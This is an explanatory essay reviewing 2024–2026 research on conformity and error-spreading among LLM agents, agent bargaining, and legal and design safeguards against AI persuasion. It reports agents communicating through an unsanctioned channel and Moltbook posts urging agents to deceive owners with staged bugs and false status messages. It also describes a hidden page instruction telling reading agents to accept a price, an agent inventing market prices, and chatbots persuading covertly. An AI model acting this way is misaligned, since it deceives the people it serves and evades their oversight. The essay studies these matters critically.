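In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open models answer questions alone. They then asked each model the questions it had got right again, this time telling it that four other models had all given the same wrong answer. The models switched to that wrong answer 22.8% of the time on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 54.8% of the time on hard science questions, and 71.0% of the time on short factual questions with no options to choose from.

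Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, which a model had little basis for keeping. Among answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it, the rate was 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on the science questions. Bigger models gave way as often as smaller ones, but models that scored higher on the multiple-choice tests gave way less. Peers that claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers that only stated the answer, and peers that gave a short reason were slightly more persuasive.

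Making models more stubborn doesn't solve the problem, because a stubborn model also rejects good corrections. With the most effective published prompt, the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept rose by 7.9 percentage points, but the share of mistakes they corrected after being shown the right answer fell by 15.3 points. Working through the question step by step raised both shares, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer, and so had some evidence that didn't come from their peers.

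*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) argues that wrong peers mislead models more than right peers correct them. The four small models tested abandoned a correct answer 62.9% of the time when six simulated peers agreed on a wrong one, and corrected a mistake 51.5% of the time when all six gave the right answer. These were increases of 47.3 and 18.8 points over the rates with a divided group. But in the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the baseline already favoured the right answer. The questions a model first got wrong were probably harder too. I therefore put more weight on the gap between 62.9% and 51.5% than on the gap between the two increases.

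Models also respond to who their peers are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label. When the researchers told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue", it followed a Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a Green majority 4.2% of the time, although the groups meant nothing. A human majority had about as much influence as an unlabelled one.

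Models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when a single dissenter from the other group gave the right answer. Averaged over several kinds of group, the rate rose from 16.7% with no dissenter to 21.4% with one. Reasoning before answering removed most of these effects, though small differences between the Blue and Green groups remained.

### When discussion spreads an error

In those experiments, the peers were lines in a prompt. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) instead had three copies of the same small model read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. For comparison, other copies reconsidered their answers equally often without seeing the others'.

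After three rounds, debate improved accuracy by about one percentage point over a simple vote on the first answers, and for one of the three models the gain could have been due to chance. Debate also led all three agents to agree on a wrong answer more often than when agents reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. When the agents started with a two-to-one split and ended up unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time, whether or not it was right.

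Such agreement is weak evidence. Suppose each of three agents is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, the vote is right only 70% of the time, and two of the agents might as well not be there. Batra and colleagues measure this with

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness and n is the number of independent voters they are worth. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone.

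The agents often decided before they wrote their arguments. The researchers took agents that were about to change their answer, stopped them just after they had read the others' messages, and made them answer at once. In 49 to 65% of cases, depending on the model, the agents already gave the answer they would later argue for.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) report in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that debate between models can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running on Ministral-3-8B, a small model, abandoned correct answers to hard arithmetic problems 70% of the time after seeing their peers' work.

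Opinions seem to change much less. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 political and social questions. Their final choice matched their first in 92 to 97% of comparisons. Instructions about tone changed what they said far more. The models strongly agreed with each other in 71 to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10 to 19% when told to be hostile. These questions had no correct answer, so the result doesn't show that newer models would resist a unanimous group on a factual question. But it is another reason not to treat agreement in a transcript as a change of mind, and for developers who want independent opinions to collect them before the agents talk.

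### Conventions in a population

Agents may also talk when nobody intended them to. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that agents in a test had communicated through an unsanctioned channel.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had LLM agents play a naming game, a relative of Lewis's signalling game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and isn't told in its prompt that it belongs to a population.

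In populations of 24 agents, everyone settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how such a bias can develop. Llama 3.1 agents first chose each letter about half the time, so testing one agent on its first move would not have revealed the bias. They nearly always repeated a letter that had worked and switched after a failure. But after failing with M and then Q, agents went back to M 85% of the time, while after failing with Q and then M, they went back to Q only 45% of the time. This preference for M spread as agents met others who had already moved towards it.

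The researchers then added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn the convention. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. With language models it ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents.

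Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg object that models may know such games from their training text and reproduce the expected outcome. In their *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models, when asked, answered that they were playing against one partner. Knowing that repetition is a good strategy also wouldn't help an agent choose a letter, or lead a population to give up a working convention. The reply is convincing about the bias and the committed minorities. Agreement itself is less surprising, since the game rewards matching and the agents almost always repeat what worked.

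Letters are harmless, but populations can also get stuck on opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told one of 50 agents what the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion, A, nearly always followed the formula

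P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided population, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards A. But if 90% of the agents start with B, then m is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only 6% of the time. Support for A falls from 10% towards 6%, and the population stays with B even though the agents lean towards A. If h were 0.3, an agent would choose A 12% of the time and the group would slowly shift to A.

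Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, could get stuck like this on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. In one demonstration, agents that never changed their minds pushed a population to the other side, and it stayed there after they left. De Marzo and colleagues write of "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but this demonstration used 35 of them against 50 ordinary agents. They call a group "misaligned" when it has settled on the opposite of its usual preference, whether or not that harms anyone.

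Tests on a small group of agents may not predict how a large group will behave. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a single Llama agent preferred one word of a pair, but populations of six or more could settle on the other.

### How agents on an open network describe people

In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) studied Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which is a less controlled setting. They searched about 1.1 million posts by more than 100,000 agents for general claims about humans, such as "humans are" followed by a description, and used GPT-5.1 to sort the results.

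It found 5,248 sentences that judged humans on competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality. Of these, 68.5% were about competence, and about 73% of all the judgements were negative. Typical complaints were that people are slow, forgetful or unable to check what agents do. Another 5,695 sentences described humans in other ways, for instance as having bodies or cultures, and 85% of those were neutral. All the candidate sentences came from about 1.4% of the posts, so they don't show that Moltbook agents spend much time disparaging people.

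A few posts were openly hostile. Some recommended manipulating owners with staged bugs or false status messages, and one called human supervision a leash. Other agents sometimes picked up the language. Of 36 posts that used words such as "meatbags" and received comments, 11 drew comments with similar words. Five of the commenters who used these words had not done so before.

These complaints may not show what agents think of us, because an owner can tell an agent to play a machine that despises people. Xu and colleagues accept that some posts may reflect an assigned persona, and they didn't compare the posts with the owners' instructions. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that a society of agents with little autonomy may be a society of their operators instead. Even without an assigned persona, a model could have learned the complaints from science fiction or from other posts on the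 site.

Researchers could separate these influences by running the same models with neutral instructions, some with access to Moltbook and some without. If hostility appeared only in agents that read the site, the other posts would be the likely cause. If it appeared only with certain owners' prompts, the likely cause would be the owners. Until somebody does this, the study is good evidence of what circulates on Moltbook but not of any attitude the models hold. The posts could still do harm, because an agent that reads them may follow their advice regardless of who first suggested it.

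### Bargaining and search

In a market, agents want different things, and the best agent for a job depends on which other agents it deals with. *GLEE* (2024) tests this with three kinds of games played in ordinary language. In bargaining, two players divide something of value. In negotiation, a seller and a buyer try to agree on a price. In persuasion, a seller tries to convince a buyer that a product is worth having.

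The negotiation game scores the buyer and seller jointly on efficiency and fairness. A result is efficient if the item sells when the buyer values it more than the seller does, and doesn't sell otherwise. A sale is fairer the closer the price is to the midpoint of their values. If the item is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, they should trade, and $50 is the fairest price.

Tennenholtz and Madmon report that no model in these games did best against every opponent. Human players either beat all the models or did much worse than them, depending on the game and the role. Results also depended on the rules, including the number of rounds and how much each side knew about the other. A company choosing a negotiating agent from a league table could therefore choose badly, because an average score doesn't show which opponents the agent does poorly against. Giving both sides the same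 model also isn't always best for the pair.

Similarity does help in search. A publisher can use an agent to rewrite a page so that it ranks higher in the search engine's ranking program. Both the agent and the ranking program may match words, compare numerical representations of meaning, or use a language model. The table gives some results from an experiment by Nachimovsky and colleagues that Tennenholtz and Madmon discuss. Higher numbers mean more successful promotion.

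| Who rewrote the page | Word-matching ranker (BM25) | Meaning-based ranker (E5) | Language-model ranker (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.071 | 0.183 | 0.078 |
| Word-matching agent | 0.430 | 0.236 | 0.049 |
| Meaning-based agent (E5) | 0.229 | 0.329 | 0.092 |
| Language-model agent (Llama) | 0.084 | 0.240 | 0.640 |

The Llama agent was easily the best at raising a page's rank with the Llama ranker, but barely better than a person with the word-matching ranker. An agent built on Gemma, another language model, scored only 0.280 with the Llama ranker, so using the same model as the ranker helped more than just using a language model. These scores measure how much a page rose in the ranking, not whether readers found it useful. If a search engine switched to a Llama ranker, publishers using Llama could gain on those who write their own pages, even if the Llama-written pages told readers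 nothing new.

### Two fair lenders and an unfair market

Lenders can influence each other's customers without communicating. A common fairness standard called equal opportunity requires that, among applicants who would repay, a lender approve the same share in every group. Tennenholtz and Madmon describe work by Gradwohl and colleagues showing that a market can be unfair even if every lender meets this standard.

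Suppose two lenders each approve 60% of creditworthy applicants from group A and 60% from group B, and everyone applies to both. For group A, the lenders use different information, so their decisions are independent. The chance that both refuse a creditworthy person is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. For group B, both lenders rely on the same credit score, so they refuse the same 40% of creditworthy applicants.

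| Creditworthy applicants who receive | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Two offers | 36% | 60% |
| One offer | 48% | 0% |
| No offer | 16% | 40% |

Each lender passes its own test, but a creditworthy person in group B is two and a half times as likely to end up without a loan. People in group B who get offers have an advantage, since they can always use one lender's offer to bargain with the other. Both groups average 1.2 offers per person, so the market would treat them equally only if a second offer were worth as much to a borrower as the first, which is hardly ever true.

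A gap can also appear when the lenders don't serve the same people. Suppose two lenders decide independently and each approves 60% of the creditworthy applicants it sees from either group, but only half of group B can apply to the second lender, perhaps because it has few branches where they live. In group A, 84% of creditworthy people get at least one offer. In group B, half of them have the same 84% chance and the other half have a 60% chance, so 72% get at least one offer.

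Neither lender could find these problems in its own records. A regulator would have to match applications across lenders, and even then might not know which lender should change. In the first example, either lender could help by using different information about group B, but neither has broken the rule it was given.

### Do agents serve the people they represent?

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent that bargains for someone gets that person a good result in two tasks, arranging a meeting and buying a product. In the buying task, the agent's main score is the share of the available gain it wins for its user, calculated much like the reward in SocialRL's price tasks. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $95 scores 0.125. A second score, due diligence, compares each step with what a simple but competent negotiator would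 have done, such as making a counteroffer or checking the calendar before answering. This helps distinguish skill from luck, since an agent that accepts the first offer may happen to receive a good one.

GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly every task. But as buyers, all four scored close to zero, meaning the seller took almost the whole gain. GPT-4.1 was both careless and unsuccessful in 95% of the buying tasks. The other three usually followed a sensible procedure but still got a poor price. The models did better when negotiating meetings, though the average result was still closer to what the other side wanted.

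Explicit instructions to advocate for the user raised GPT-5.4's scores by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for purchases, but barely helped GPT-4.1. When the other side used pressure or tricks to get a meeting time, all models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with it, and users got much worse results.

Hua and colleagues blame the habits that make a chatbot pleasant, such as volunteering information and giving way at the first sign of resistance. That is probably part of the explanation, since their training greatly improved a small model's results on these tasks. But the seller in Microsoft's test was always Gemini 3 Flash, which took nearly everything when selling and almost nothing when buying. The seller also made the first offer, always above the buyer's limit. So the model's role and the opening offer may matter as much as these habits.

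The meeting task also makes the two people's preferences exact opposites, so any compromise lowers the user's score. Real colleagues often share some preferences, and Ines might accept a worse time to stay on good terms with Marek. Microsoft acknowledges that its scores ignore relationships. The buying results are harder to excuse, because few people would want an agent that gives a stranger the whole gain.

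### Lying to somebody's agent

Suppose Ines's agent is haggling over a projector, and the seller's agent invents a rival bid of $90 to push up the price. Ines never sees the message. If her agent is only software, with no beliefs that matter morally, the seller may seem to have deceived nobody.

I think that is a mistake. Ines pays more because of a false statement designed to make her pay more. A seller who lied to her secretary would have cheated her in the same way, whether or not the secretary felt wronged. We don't need to settle whether machines have minds to see that Ines has lost money she was entitled to keep.

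Microsoft compares such agents to lawyers and financial advisers, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality. Those duties explain why Ines's agent should keep her spending limit secret, but not what it owes the seller. Human representatives also face limits on how they treat the other side. For example, a lawyer may stay silent about what a client would accept, but may not forge a document to get a better settlement.

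The best argument for allowing some deception is that hagglers expect it. If both owners know that their agents will say "I can't go above $80" when they can, neither has much reason to complain, just as nobody complains about lies in Werewolf. But this depends on what the owners have accepted. The argument justifies bluffing about one's own limit much better than inventing a bid or hiding a defect, and many people who let an agent buy for them will never have thought about those last two tactics.

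Some tricks that work on agents have no close equivalent with people. A seller could hide a line in a product page telling any software that reads it to accept the listed price. This interferes with Ines's agent without affecting her own reasoning, so it isn't manipulation of her in the usual sense. A rule against manipulating people could miss it, although it may cost her more than flattery would.

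Deceiving an agent isn't always wrong, because its owner may have no right to the truth. If a fraudster's agent asks for Ines's bank details and her agent gives false ones, the fraudster loses only the chance to rob her. Tricking the agents in Microsoft's adversarial tests doesn't harm anyone either, because those agents represent invented people.

The seller may not have asked for the lie. His agent may have learned to lie in training, as SocialRL's haggling agent learned to invent market prices. An owner who had no reason to expect the lie is less to blame than one who ordered it. But if the seller finds out about the invented bid and keeps the extra money, he has no more right to it than if a human employee had told the lie.

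## Safeguards against harmful influence

The simplest safeguard is to inform people. Ines can object to the invented bid only if somebody tells her about it, and a voter can allow for a chatbot's bias only if she knows who it works for. Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI.

### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

Knowing that a persuader is a machine seems to give people little protection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6. The chatbot used the information prompt from the *Science* trials, which also told it to hide its goal. Some participants saw no label, while others saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out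 of 100 without the label and 13.1 with it.

Participants learned almost nothing new from the label, since 98 to 99% of them in every group knew they had talked with an AI. But labels also failed to reduce persuasion in an experiment where the author wasn't obvious. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies. They told some readers an expert AI had written it, told others a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who the author was. Of those who weren't told, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made a difference of about 0.1 points compared with no label.

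Some earlier experiments found that people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were attributed to AI. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which the same arguments received lower ratings when they were labeled as AI-generated. But people can call an argument weak and still be persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's physiological signals. After a disclosure halfway through the session, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the direction in which their attitudes moved didn't change.

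Labelling a chatbot as an AI might even make it more influential. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against their first view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino attributes this to people thinking that an AI's opinions are fixed, so they see little point in trying to change them.

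*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study that found no such difference. Its chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories equally well whether people thought it was a machine or a person. The topics may explain the conflict, since people have more reason to argue about a conspiracy they believe in than about a preference for running before breakfast. Tomaino's finding is therefore more worrying for everyday advice, such as what to buy or where to travel, than for politics.

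### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This cut the effect to 6.3 points. These participants reported arguing back more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, which fits Tomaino's idea that arguing protects people. They also supported penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot more strongly.

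It isn't clear which part of the card reduced the conversation's influence. Participants already had reason to expect a one-sided case, because the researchers had introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The order to conceal the goal may have reduced its influence most. If so, a campaign could remove that order from its prompt, disclose the rest honestly and lose much less influence.

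A warning was less effective in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. The researchers then asked participants which books the system had promoted. The detection score is the average share of those answers that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no promotion as zero.

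| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

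The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning could be chance. Judging by the margins of error, the warning's true effect could range from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. Shoppers may also have had less reason to resist than voters, because a sponsored book can still be a good one. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, people who had faced the persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as anyone else.

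Disclosure seems to work best when it is specific and is given during the persuasion, as in the *DISARM* experiment, where people saw the chatbot's manipulative tactics named as they talked with it. However, disclosures depend on an honest source. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit, and they warn that people may stop noticing such disclosures.

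### Rules for the model itself

Developers also try to stop their models from manipulating people. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, it should treat that as a warning sign. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, bars the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including, in the 2025 version, through selective emphasis.

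These rules cover more than the eight cues in DeepMind's test, because they apply to whatever method the model uses. They are also harder to check, and writing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Salvi and colleagues used five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences in how well they steered shoppers, even when instructed to hide the steering. A developer could reasonably let a shop's chatbot promote the shop's products, as a human assistant would, but letting it conceal the promotion is much harder to defend.

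A requirement that a model be accurate is relatively easy to state. In a trial by Costello and colleagues, it made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but the model could still mislead people by selecting which facts to present.

None of these safeguards restrains someone who downloads an open model and retrains it. Hackenburg and colleagues' small Llama model shows how cheaply a campaign could do this. The developer can train a model to refuse covert persuasion, but anyone with the weights can train the refusal out. Licence terms deter only people the developer can find and sue.

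For open models, the safeguards have to apply to whoever runs the chatbot, or to the apps and social networks that carry it. EU transparency law partly does this. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* that the duties apply to AI systems, not models, so they cover a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model. But an anonymous group abroad would probably ignore them.

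### Testing before release

A developer can also measure how manipulative a model is before releasing it. Google DeepMind has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company watches for. King explained in March 2026 that the threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The tests build on the experiments with 10,101 people, and the company plans to extend them to audio, video and agents.

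OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list, saying it would deal with the risk through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks only abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

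Persuasion fits that definition badly, so the decision was consistent with it. But the replacement safeguards mostly act after a model is released, and a usage ban works only if OpenAI notices the campaign. The decision also leaves the public with less information about whether each new model is more persuasive than the last.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Google have signed it. Akbulut and colleagues note that it defines manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. They argue that tests before release should also count attempts to manipulate, because at that stage developers can observe a model's behaviour but can't yet observe the harm.

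Even a good test is useful only for a limited time, because it measures one version of a model with certain prompts. Prompting and post-training made large differences in the *Science* trials, so a low score for the released version is weak evidence about what a customer could do with a better prompt.

### What EU law bans and requires

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the main ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

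- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines for either can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The newest additions to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026, concern nudification apps and child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

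Manipulation can fall under the Act even if nobody intended it. The European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, which is how sycophancy can arise. But it excuses behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider took suitable precautions. It also exempts lawful persuasion, which it describes as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to decide for themselves.

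Of the three chatbots used earlier to compare definitions of manipulation, the patient's is the most likely to break this law, if a misleading figure deters him from having an operation he needs. The saver's chatbot almost certainly doesn't break it, because she ends up with the best fund. The voter's chatbot would be a difficult case even if half of its forty claims were false, because a regulator would have to show that they caused someone significant harm.

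Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover. The experiments suggest that this disclosure won't make chatbots much less persuasive. It should still help against deception about identity, for instance when a cloned voice is used to impersonate somebody's daughter. The article doesn't require disclosure of whom a chatbot works for or what it is meant to make people believe.

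### Small effects on many people

Suppose a shop's chatbot misleads ten million customers into paying €2 too much. Together they lose €20 million, but nobody loses enough for the harm to seem significant. The European Commission lists the number of people affected among the factors to consider, yet it also writes that individual effects should be "always material and significant in each case". These statements are hard to reconcile when every individual loss is small.

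Other laws can cover customers who are overcharged. EU consumer law bans misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, even if the harm isn't significant. But it doesn't cover decisions about how to vote. The EU's rules on political advertising require advertisers to identify political ads and name their sponsors, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that those rules don't govern AI chatbots.

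Political opinion is therefore the main gap in these safeguards. If covert persuasion by a popular chatbot shifted the vote among ten million people by one percentage point, as in Velez and colleagues' very uncertain estimate, 100,000 of them would vote differently. None of them would have an obvious injury to complain about, and most would probably defend their choice as their own.

Proving the effect would be difficult too. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift in an evenly divided vote. A regulator could not detect such a shift by interviewing voters or reading a few conversations. Checking the chatbot's instructions for a hidden political goal would be far easier, so a ban on hidden goals would be more practical here than a rule that requires proof of harm. Such a ban would sometimes punish a company whose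 chatbot had persuaded nobody, but that seems acceptable.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have passed laws specifically for companion apps, mostly in response to the deaths of young users. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue.

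The rules on suicidal thoughts address the most serious risk. The reminders will probably help less, since nearly all users already know they are talking to software. A lonely adult could also become attached to a companion without ever using it long enough to see the three-hour notice; participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day. Neither law bans companions from making users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

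In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules that go further. They would forbid providers from making dependence a design goal or obstructing users who want to leave, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The rules would address the conduct that wrongs the widower with the companion app. But a regulator would have to distinguish designs that encourage dependence from designs that people simply enjoy, and companies have every reason to claim that people simply enjoy theirs.

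EU law faces the same difficulty. The Commission treats a companion app as potentially illegal if it makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, but as lawful if it is merely human-like and engaging. The second ban in Article 5 doesn't cover loneliness, so a lonely middle-aged user would usually have to rely on the first ban.

### Would strict rules block useful persuasion?

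Persuasive chatbots can also do good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by about 20%. A health service might use a similar chatbot to answer worries about vaccines. If the law required the chatbot to state its purpose as bluntly as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card did, it might lose half its effect, and people might think worse of the health service.

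Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that the models' persuasiveness is good, because they can do on a large scale what people have always done by talking. Stafford adds that people rarely hear only one side, especially during an election. This is a fair reply to alarm about open campaigning but a weaker defence of hidden persuasion, because opponents can't answer arguments they don't know about.

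Strict rules would still allow much of the useful persuasion. A chatbot can correct false beliefs without lying, and GPT-4o was almost as good at arguing against conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate. The chatbot doesn't need to pass for a person either, since the study Dolan describes found the same effect when people saw it as a machine.

A duty to reveal its purpose is the rule most likely to make a chatbot that argues for the truth less effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested policy questions, on which people may reasonably resent being steered, so the loss could be smaller for a chatbot that openly offers to check a claim. Exempting chatbots that argue for the truth would avoid the loss, but somebody would have to decide in advance which ones qualify. Governments and campaigns would apply for the exemption, including those that spread false claims and are just as sure they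 deserve it.
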